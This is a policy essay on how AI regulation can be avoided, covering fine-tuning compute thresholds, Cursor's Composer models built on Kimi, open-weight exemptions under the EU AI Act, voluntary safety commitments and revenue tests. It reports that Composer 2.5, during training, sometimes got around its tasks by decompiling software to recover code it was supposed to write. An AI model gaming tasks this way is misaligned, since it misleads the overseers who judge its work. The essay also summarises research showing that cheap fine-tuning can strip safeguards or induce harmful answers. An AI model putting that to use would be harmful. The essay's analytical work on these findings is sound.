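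In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos report a statistically significant gain of about 2% in a model's general performance once fine-tuning reaches 14.4% of the original training compute. They recommend counting fine-tuning toward US thresholds when it uses more than 15% of the original compute, which is less than half the EU's limit.

That estimate comes from models that predate 2025, and reinforcement learning has since become much more effective. The reinforcement learning that made DeepSeek's R1-Zero far better at mathematics used only about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Another company doing the same work would have stayed below the one-third limit.

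Fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour with very little compute. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile or harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, which the original model did not do. That rate isn't typical, because the researchers selected the questions and the effect was weaker in some other models. Assuming 1,000 tokens per example and 200 billion active parameters (OpenAI hasn't published the real number), one pass through the data would take about 7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a millionth of the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

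Safeguards are similarly fragile, because developers usually add them in a late and fairly small stage of training, and more training can undo them. Removing dangerous material from the pre-training data works better than earlier safeguards. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed texts about biological threats, and the resulting models resisted attempts to teach them the material with up to 300 million tokens of further training. But that is well under 1% of the data developers normally use for pre-training, so an attacker could train on much more and still use far less than a third of the pre-training amount.

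### The burden on harmless modifiers

Lowering the limit would cover more modifications, but most modifications are harmless. A hospital might fine-tune a model on its own forms, or a game studio on its characters' dialogue. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that many EU businesses don't develop general-purpose models. It also cites Epoch AI's count of at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, and any popular one can have many fine-tuned versions. Fine-tuning DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student cost about $2,000 by the earlier estimate, which is less than a lawyer would charge for a week's work.

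*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) would therefore put most duties on the original developer and give modifiers voluntary guidance, with binding duties to follow if modified models cause enough harm. Those duties would apply only to people who modify an already regulated model, and only above a high limit, for example 10% of the compute threshold for original developers. In the EU, where that threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP, the limit would be 10²⁴. For the largest models, though, this is much stricter than the one-third rule, and would cover the company that used 10²⁵ FLOP to modify a 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP model. The paper also warns that modifiers may not be able to measure their compute accurately, and suggests using the amount of fine-tuning data instead.

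The concern about burden seems right, especially for rules that try to catch small, dangerous changes by counting compute. A threshold low enough to catch fine-tuning on 6,000 examples would catch nearly everyone who modifies a model. For changes of that size, it makes more sense to have the original developer test what happens when someone fine-tunes its model, since one company's tests can then cover thousands of modifiers. This approach doesn't address large modifications, whose results the original developer is much less able to predict.

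### Cursor's Composer

Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. Users noticed references in it to Moonshot's Kimi models, and Cursor then confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on the open-weight Kimi K2.5. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the compute behind the final model came from the base (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026)). Cursor says its own work accounted for 85% of the compute behind the next version, Composer 2.5, which started from the same Kimi model.

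According to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor first continued the pre-training on a large dataset, mostly code. It then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks, in an environment that closely copied its own product. By Cursor's figures, Composer 2.5 scored 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of software repairs in several programming languages, against 80.5% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7.

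If a quarter of Composer 2's compute came from Moonshot, Cursor added three times the original amount, or nine times the EU's limit for a modifier, which is a third of the original compute. For Composer 2.5 it added 5.7 times the original amount. Outsiders can't check these shares, and Cursor may have included compute that the EU doesn't count, such as some of what it used to generate attempts during reinforcement learning. But Cursor would have to exclude almost 90% of the compute it added to Composer 2 to get under the limit.

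The totals are less certain. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) says Moonshot trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, starting from the earlier Kimi K2. With 32 billion active parameters, that stage took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If Kimi K2's pre-training used about as many tokens, the base model took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total.

| | Total if the base took 2.9 × 10²⁴ | Total if the base took 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
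| --- | --- | --- |
| Composer 2 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.3 × 10²⁵ |
| Composer 2.5 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

On either assumption, the base model is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and both Composer models are above it, because the guidelines count the compute used to produce any weights that a model starts from. Cursor could argue that a model specialised for programming isn't general-purpose, but this would be difficult if the model also answers questions and writes plans. All four totals are below California's threshold of 10²⁶, so neither Composer model is a frontier model there.

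This is almost certainly drift. Cursor wanted a strong programming model that was cheap to run, and an open-weight base saved it the cost of pre-training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* later announced a larger model, trained from scratch with ten times the total compute, which would put it above the 10²⁶ threshold on either assumption. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August (Cursor, 2026) and had renamed the tool Grok Build by December, according to Ehsan (2026).

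### Originate-to-distribute lending

Before the 2008 crisis, many American mortgages passed through a similar chain. A lender made the loan and sold it, a bank packaged thousands of loans into securities, a rating agency graded the securities, and investors bought them. No company was responsible for the whole process. Economists call this *originate-to-distribute* lending. The lender knew the borrower best but earned its fee when it made the loan, so it had little reason to care whether the borrower would repay years later.

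Keys, Mukherjee, Seru and Vig (2010), in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, tested whether lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loans. Loans to borrowers with credit scores just above 620 were easier to sell than loans to those just below, although the borrowers were nearly identical. Among loans with little documentation, those just above the line defaulted about 10–25% more often, which suggests that lenders did check less carefully. Bubb and Kaufman (2014) argue instead that lenders used 620 as a cutoff for their own checks, and would have done so whether or not they planned to sell the loans.

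At least three companies were involved in making Composer 2. Moonshot trained the base model, Kimi K2.5, Fireworks AI ran the platform for hosting and training models, and Cursor produced the final model. Moonshot said that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership (Willison, 2026). The EU's rule makes Cursor responsible for its part, but SB 53 gave none of the three companies any duties for Composer 2.

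Cursor had a better reason to check its product than a mortgage lender did, because it sold Composer under its own name and would lose customers if the product worked badly. That incentive doesn't extend to harm to outsiders, such as the victims of a cyberattack. The AI chain is also harder to regulate because developers change the model along the way, whereas a mortgage is the same loan after each sale, so careful checks at the start would have protected everyone later on. During Composer 2.5's training, the model sometimes found ways around its tasks, in one case by decompiling software to recover code that it was supposed to write. Cursor found this with its own monitoring tools, and Moonshot could not have found it by testing Kimi K2.5.

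After the crisis, US regulators generally required companies that package loans into securities to keep at least 5% of the credit risk. SB 1047's duties for derivatives were the closest AI equivalent, since they would have left the original developer with some responsibility after other companies changed its model. The one-third rule fits a modification as large as Cursor's better, because it puts the testing duties on the company that has the final model.

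## Open-weight models and the exemptions for them

Cursor could build on Kimi K2.5 because Moonshot had published the model's weights. The EU's AI Act reduces the duties of some developers that publish weights. California, New York and Illinois decide coverage by training compute, so a developer's duties there are the same whether or not it publishes the weights.

### Which duties the EU waives

| Duty (article of the AI Act) | Closed model | Open-source model | Open-source model with systemic risk |
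| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical documentation for the authorities (53(1)(a)) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model (53(1)(b)) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy (53(1)(c)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content (53(1)(d)) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign providers (54) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Testing, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity (55) | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

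The text of the exemption in Article 53 has not changed since 2025. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, changed other parts of the Act, but the European Commission's *Article 53*, which gives the text as of July 27, 2026, shows no amendment to the exemption.

Two of the waived duties require developers to give other people information about the model, some of which those people can find out for themselves if they have the weights. They can't find out what the developer trained it on. The European Commission's *Recital 104* gives this as the reason for keeping the copyright policy and the training summary. The concern is realistic, since none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

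The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk because, according to the same recital, transparency and an open licence are not enough to excuse their developers from the Act's duties. This makes sense, because publishing a model lets others test it for dangerous abilities but doesn't ensure that anyone has done so before the release.

Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025) lists other provisions that cover what people build around models. Under Article 2(12), the Act does not apply to free and open-source AI *systems* (finished applications, as opposed to models) unless they are high-risk, prohibited, or subject to transparency duties, as chatbots are. Article 25(4) exempts people who publish free tools and components from a duty to assist the makers of high-risk systems, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models.

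### Licences and payment

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence qualifies only if anyone can obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without paying. The developer can ask for credit, require later versions to carry the same terms, and forbid uses that pose a significant risk to public safety. A licence does not qualify if it allows only research, bans redistribution, or demands a separate agreement from companies with many users.

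Moonshot has used licences that probably fall on opposite sides of this line. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) compares them. The licence for Kimi K2 was the standard MIT free-software licence plus a requirement that any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue display the name "Kimi K2". This is a demand for credit, so the licence probably qualifies for the exemption, although a regulator might object that the requirement depends on scale. The licence for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, requires a company that sells access to models, and whose group has earned more than $20 million over any 12 months, to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially. That term should rule out the exemption for K3, whatever its training compute. Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" and avoids the term "open source".

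The developer also can't make money from the release itself. Under the guidelines, a release counts as monetised if academics get the model free but businesses pay, if users have to buy support, or if the model is available only on the developer's own website alongside advertisements. Requiring users' personal data usually counts too. Posting the model in an open repository is not in itself monetisation, according to the recital text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, and optional paid services are allowed. A company can therefore publish a model's weights, sell access to its own hosted copy and still qualify.

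### From developer to user

Kimi K2.5 shows how duties change along the chain. The earlier estimates put it below the EU's systemic-risk threshold. Its model card lists a modified MIT licence, so suppose it qualifies for the exemption. Suppose also that a software company fine-tunes it slightly to summarise job applications, and another company puts the result into a recruitment product.

| Step | Duties for Kimi K2.5 | Duties for a similar open model above 10²⁶ FLOP |
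| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer | EU: copyright policy and training summary. US states: none | EU: full documentation and systemic-risk duties. US states: transparency and incident reports, and more for large developers |
| Host | None as a model provider | None as a model provider |
| Modifier | None, if it adds less than a third of the original compute | The same in the EU, and probably none in the US states |
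| Application builder | EU: rules for AI systems, which are strict for recruitment | The same |
| User | EU: some duties for an employer that uses a high-risk system, none for a private person | The same |

Moonshot is the provider even if it uploads the weights to another company's platform, such as Hugging Face. The guidelines treat that upload as placing the model on the EU market. A company that later runs the model for paying customers doesn't become its provider just by doing so. Several companies usually do this. Willison found seven offering K3 through the marketplace OpenRouter soon after its release. Moonshot can run a filter on its own service to block dangerous requests, but it can't make sure anyone else does.

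The recruitment company is in the hardest position. It must meet the rules for its own product, but the exemption frees Moonshot from giving it the documentation that a closed developer would have to provide. It has to rely on its own tests and on the basic facts about the model's capabilities and limitations that Moonshot must publish to qualify for the exemption.

The compute used to train a model greatly affects its developer's duties but barely affects anyone else's. The three American states would require reports from the developer of an open model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the reports would miss a lot because the developer can't see what happens on other people's computers. One of the four kinds of reportable incident in California's SB 53 is unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but hardly any access is unauthorised if the developer has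 let everyone download the weights.

### How capable open models are

DeepSeek's R1 was an open-weight model trained with well below 10²⁵ FLOP, and it was among the best models of its time. It has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek pre-trained its base on 14.8 trillion tokens, which takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Adding a fifth for reinforcement learning gives about 4 × 10²⁴. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that R1 came out 130 days after a closed model first reached the same score. Under today's rules, the provider of a new model with R1's licence and compute would need only the copyright policy and the training summary, unless the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk.

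Newer open models may be in the same position. Raschka lists Amazon's Ergo with 55 billion active parameters. At that size, it could train on about 30 trillion tokens, twice as many as DeepSeek used for R1's base, before pre-training alone took it past 10²⁵ FLOP.

Raschka measures how far an open model trails closed ones by finding the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 337 points against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. The best American open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

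Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap in hacking ability is somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months. All of these figures compare models that the public can use. Closed developers often have stronger unreleased models, so open models are further behind the true frontier.

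These gaps are short compared with the time it takes to pass a law. If a closed model gains a dangerous ability and its developer adds safeguards, an open model will probably have a similar ability within about half a year, with whatever safeguards its own developer chose.

British and American government testers assessed Kimi K3's cyber capabilities shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The testers also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best models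 did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

K3 was clearly weaker than the American models, but the testers had turned off those models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions, to measure their maximum capabilities. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an ordinary criminal would probably find less difference between the models than the scores suggest.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

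Moonshot took more precautions with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026. It removed hacking-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks, while trying to preserve general coding skill. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

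Moonshot tested the effect by having models find and exploit software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
| --- | --- |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

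The cuts put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model instead of above it, which fits Moonshot's stated aim. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3. A model that is very good at programming will be fairly good at hacking even if its developer removes the training on hacking.

Moonshot appears to have made this choice itself. The EU's systemic-risk duties may apply to K3.1 Pro, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters. They require providers to assess and reduce risks, but they don't prescribe data filtering or a maximum score. The three state laws don't require anyone to filter data. China had proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the release, which may have influenced how Moonshot presented the model. But the proposal can hardly explain the filtering, which Moonshot had to do before or during training.

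A voluntary safeguard like this can disappear with the next release. Moonshot could decide that filtering lowers its scores on coding tests too much, or a competitor could publish an unfiltered model, and no law discussed so far would necessarily prevent either. Other people can also fine-tune the published weights on hacking material to try to restore what Moonshot removed. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments suggest that restoring filtered knowledge is harder than undoing ordinary safety training, though they dealt with biology.

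### The case for and against open weights

Openness has considerable benefits. Researchers can study an open model's internal workings and repeat each other's experiments on a version that doesn't change. Customers can keep confidential data on their own machines and switch hosts if prices rise. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a tool that diagnoses diseased cassava leaves on a farmer's phone without an internet connection. Moonshot argues that open models also help defenders, because more organisations can look for flaws in their own software, including old systems that get little attention.

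Open weights allow less inspection than the word "open" implies. In Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, Stanford computer scientist James Landay warns that users may not know what went into such a model. Someone who has the weights can test how the model behaves, but can't easily tell from billions of numbers whether the developer trained it to misbehave in rare situations.

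The main objection is that the developer can't recall the weights or stop users from removing the safeguards. If someone discovers a dangerous ability a month after release, a closed model's developer can add a filter or withdraw the model, but an open model's developer can do so only on its own service.

For most open-weight models, the benefits clearly outweigh the risks, because these models can't do much harm even without safeguards. The EU is right to treat the most capable ones differently, but its compute threshold can miss some of them, as R1 shows.

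### Why developers publish weights

*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) describes how a company could publish weights to get the exemption yet keep others from making much use of them, for example by imposing a restrictive licence or releasing a model so expensive to run that few others can use it. Its argument relies on comparisons with other industries, such as Japan's use of a research exemption to continue whaling. The paper acknowledges that little avoidance of the AI Act had been documented at the time, and no clear case of a developer releasing weights for the exemption has emerged since.

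The savings are also too small to be a likely motive. Yew and colleagues cite estimates of up to €400,000 for bringing some systems and models into compliance with the whole Act. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run just below 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $14 million, so even if the exemption saved the full €400,000, that would be only about 3% of the cost of training. To qualify, the developer would have to let competitors sell its model.

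Commercial motives explain the releases much better. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it launched K3 because it ran out of computing capacity. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, points out that publishing the weights lets other companies serve the model on their own chips, while Moonshot can still sell subscriptions and access. American export controls make publishing weights more attractive to Chinese developers by limiting their supply of advanced chips.

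The timing is also consistent with developers having motives other than the exemption. Meta released Llama in 2023 and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before the EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect that August. Bank-sponsored conduits, by contrast, would have lost money without their capital exemption. Moonshot later gave K3 a licence that probably disqualifies it from the open-weight exemption, to earn money from large hosting companies. This evidence is limited, because K3 had no exemption to lose if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. But it suggests that Moonshot wrote the licence with revenue in mind, which makes open-weight releases another case of drift.

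## Company lists, voluntary commitments and revenue tests

Moonshot decided on its own to filter Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. Other developers have promised governments in writing to take certain precautions. Such a promise binds only the companies that sign it, so its regulatory perimeter is a list of names that a developer can stay off by not signing. Revenue tests also apply to developers rather than models, but a company can't opt out of them.

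### The commitments of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised, among other things, to run adversarial tests on their own models to find dangerous abilities, to protect unreleased weights and to report what their models can and can't do. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia and IBM, and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

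The July version of the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any already released. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Read literally, the September wording leaves out a smaller model that a company distils from its flagship, however capable the smaller model is.

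Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a framework setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025 (MLex, 2025), bringing the total to 20. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows no additions since then.

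### Whether companies kept their promises

Publishing a framework is the simplest test of the Seoul commitments. Eight of the 20 companies had not published one, including all three Chinese signatories (MiniMax, Zhipu and 01.ai), according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the other twelve companies' documents against 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best practice from each of its competitors would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't only a result of applying older industries' standards to a young one. The criteria are open to dispute, though, because one of the study's authors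 had helped write the framework they were based on.

The wording of the frameworks matters more than the scores. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" an important step, such as pausing development, or would take it "as appropriate". California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but a developer that promised only to consider pausing can decide against it and still comply. Several companies also measured risk relative to their competitors, so if one lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their own rules. Some had already weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

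Wang and colleagues assessed companies' conduct under the White House commitments, based on what the companies had disclosed by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, and two researchers independently scored all 16 companies on each. The two agreed on about three-quarters of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

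Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure.) Eleven companies scored zero, although some may have had good security and sensibly not disclosed it. The scores for labelling AI-generated audio and images overstated what companies had done. Fourteen companies got full marks, many of them because they don't make models that produce either.

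The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better. If so, a longer list doesn't bring a proportional increase in safety. The study didn't compare signatories with companies that never signed, so it can't show how much of this work the signatories would have done anyway.

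### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice differs from these promises because the AI Act applies whether or not a company signs. The code describes one way to meet the Act's duties, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of systemic-risk models. Companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025) reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

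Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported about 26 early signatories. By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta had refused to sign, and none of the large Chinese developers was on the list.

Refusing to sign the code doesn't release Meta from any of the Act's duties. The European Commission explains that a provider that doesn't sign has to demonstrate compliance by other means, and xAI has to do the same for transparency and copyright. A company therefore loses an easy way to prove compliance if it refuses to sign the code, but it loses nothing by refusing to sign the Seoul commitments.

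### The agreements of 2026

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tests models before release under agreements with individual developers. It was already working with Anthropic and OpenAI when it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that the tests can measure capabilities that safeguards would otherwise block.

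Testing nearly became compulsory. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recounts that the White House considered a government review of the most capable systems after Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April. The executive order that followed in June set up only a voluntary scheme. Hale's *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (2026) reported that later that month the White House was still publicly urging Meta to submit its models.

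On September 29, President Trump published an accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). It is a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits. Duball (*White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*) describes it as a continuation of self-regulation. Stan (2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire outside safety auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

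| Developer | White House, 2023–24 | Seoul, 2024–25 | EU Code | CAISI testing agreement by June 2026 | Accord of September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, Google, OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| xAI | No | Yes | Safety chapter only | Yes | Yes |
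| Nvidia | Yes | Yes, from 2025 | No | No | Yes |
| MiniMax, Zhipu | No | Yes, but no framework by November 2025 | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot | No | No | No | No | No |

The last row includes Moonshot, which developed the best open-weight model in December 2026. Amazon, which developed the best American one, is not part of either of that year's US agreements. Both companies have the same legal duties as if they had signed everything. The EU's rules apply to any general-purpose model they place on the EU market, and the three state laws apply if they train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations.

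### The revenue test

The three state laws apply even to companies that refuse to sign voluntary commitments, but they put much lighter duties on a developer with a lot of capital and little revenue.

California legislators first proposed a revenue test of $100 million "to avoid over-burdening smaller startups", as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection put it. They raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, according to the committee's analysis of the final bill, *SB 53* (2025).

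A frontier developer below that figure still has to publish a transparency report for each new model it releases. The report needs only basic facts, such as the release date, the languages the model supports and a way to contact the developer, and doesn't have to mention risk. The developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but it faces no civil penalty if it does.

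Suppose a laboratory raises $5 billion from investors and earns $50 million a year. At the chip prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $139 million, so the laboratory could pay for about 36 of them and stay in the lighter tier. This is a gap in the law, but no laboratory with so little revenue is yet publicly known to have trained a model above the threshold.

The gap is widest for a laboratory that uses its best models only internally, for instance to automate its own research. Because it has released no models or products, it has little revenue and no transparency report to publish. It would have to report a critical safety incident, but it wouldn't have to send the state the regular summaries of internal risk that large developers do, so the state would otherwise hear very little from it.

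The test also uses revenue from the previous calendar year, so a company that earns $100 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 doesn't become a large developer until January 2028.

Counting affiliates' revenue closes part of the gap. An affiliate is a company that controls the developer, that the developer controls, or that has the same owner. A large technology company therefore can't qualify for the lighter duties by moving its frontier research into a subsidiary with no sales. For example, SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026. The law adds the two companies' revenue together, and SpaceX earns billions, so Cursor's own sales hardly matter. If Cursor's next model passes 10²⁶ operations, as its plans imply, the heavier duties should apply.

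But affiliation requires control. If five investors each own 15% of a laboratory and none controls it, their revenue doesn't count, even if each earns more than $100 billion a year. The $5 billion laboratory would probably be in this position.

Sparing startups is a reasonable aim, but it's a weak reason to exempt companies that have already passed the compute threshold. On the earlier assumptions, compliance might cost a large developer $7 million a year, which is 5% of the chip cost of a single training run at 10²⁶ operations, so a company that can afford the run can also afford the safety framework. The case for an exemption will get stronger as cheaper chips let smaller companies reach the threshold. A test based on spending, like the one in the proposed federal FRONTIER Act, would suit companies past the threshold better than one based on sales.

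### Leveraged lending

Bank regulators have seen what can happen when a rule restrains some companies but not their competitors. On March 21, 2013, the three federal bank regulators (the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC) issued joint guidance telling banks to be more careful with leveraged loans, which are loans to companies that already have a lot of debt, often to finance a takeover. Under the guidance, for example, debt of more than six times a borrower's annual earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation would raise concerns in most industries. Private credit funds and other nonbank lenders didn't have to follow the guidance.

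Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, studied how lending by different kinds of lender changed after the guidance. The guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after regulators clarified it in a list of questions and answers published in November 2014. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks. They didn't find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks, but they found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund the new loans.

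That borrowing is why the paper's title refers to a revolving door. Suppose a bank that would have lent $100 to an indebted company instead lends $70 to a fund, which adds $30 from its investors and makes the same loan. The investors lose their money first, so the bank is safer than if it had lent directly, as long as losses stay below $30. If losses are larger, the bank loses money on a loan that the guidance had discouraged it from making, and its supervisor may find the risk harder to see. The example is simplified, and Kim and colleagues don't claim to have traced individual loans through the chain. The concern is still current, and White & Case's *Migration of corporate lending from banks to private credit* quotes a recent warning that losses could return to banks in this way.

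On December 5, 2025, two of the three regulators withdrew the guidance. They said it had caused a significant drop in banks' share of the market, "pushing this type of lending outside of the regulatory perimeter" (OCC and FDIC (2025)). They also considered it too broad, since it covered some loans to financially strong companies. The Federal Reserve had not withdrawn its version at the time, according to Mayer Brown (2025). The two regulators thus used the migration of lending to nonbanks as a reason to relax the rule for banks, though they could also have asked for power to extend it to nonbanks. AI companies that have signed commitments could make the same argument by pointing to competitors that haven't.

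The guidance wasn't a law, and Mayer Brown considers it an open question whether the remaining version has any legal effect. Large banks changed their lending anyway, presumably because examiners expected them to and could make things difficult for them in other ways. The White House and Seoul commitments had no examiners. A company could sign them and do little, so it had no need to move work elsewhere to avoid them. Companies are more likely to move work if the promises become hard to keep, for example because the accord's auditors turn out to be strict.

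The AI equivalent of the bank's $70 loan would be a signatory buying a minority stake in an unlisted laboratory or renting it chips. The signatory would then share in the profits of a laboratory that had made no promises. Companies make such deals for ordinary commercial reasons, and there is no evidence so far that anyone has used one to avoid a safety commitment, but neither the lists nor the affiliate test would detect it if someone did.

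### How well lists work

Lists are quicker to set up than laws. The first seven companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments almost two and a half years before SB 53 came into force, and the accord's signatories are due to have auditors a year before Illinois requires audits. The early lists also included most of the companies that mattered. For example, the seven that signed in 2023 included nearly all the leading American developers.

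A list also doesn't depend on a measurement that can go out of date. CAISI's agreement with Anthropic, for example, doesn't need a compute threshold. Voluntary commitments can later become law. CSIS compared nine state bills, international codes and company proposals, and found that all include a published safety framework and risk assessment, as the Seoul commitments do.

The claim that governments can easily extend a list is less convincing. The Seoul list gained four companies in its first nine months and none in the next 22, even though DeepSeek and Moonshot released some of the world's most capable open-weight models in that period. Adding a company to a voluntary list requires its consent, and a company has less reason to agree the more it has to hide. A regulator with formal power to designate companies could add them without their consent. Until governments have that power, voluntary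 lists are a useful stopgap for developers willing to cooperate. The EU's arrangement is better because the law still applies to a company that refuses to sign.

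## Training and offering models from other jurisdictions

A developer that can't avoid a law by declining to sign something might still try to avoid it by moving abroad. The company's headquarters, the training run, the servers that run the finished model, and the customers can each move separately. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 treat these moves differently.

| What moves abroad | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
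| --- | --- | --- |
| Headquarters | Still applies if the model is on the EU market | Still applies as written, but is hard to enforce against a company with no business in the state |
| Training run | No effect | No effect, since compute counts wherever the chips are |
| Servers | No effect if the developer still offers the model in the EU | No effect |
| Customers | No duties for a model the developer never offers in the EU | Still applies to a Californian developer, even one that sells only abroad |

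### Why the EU's rules follow the model

The AI Act covers all providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, "irrespective of whether those providers are established or located within the Union" (Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*). This includes models offered for free (White & Case's *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope, part 2*, 2024). Under European product safety law, an imported toy likewise has to meet the same standard as a local one. If the Act had covered only European developers, it would have put them at a disadvantage, and their customers could have bought unregulated models from elsewhere.

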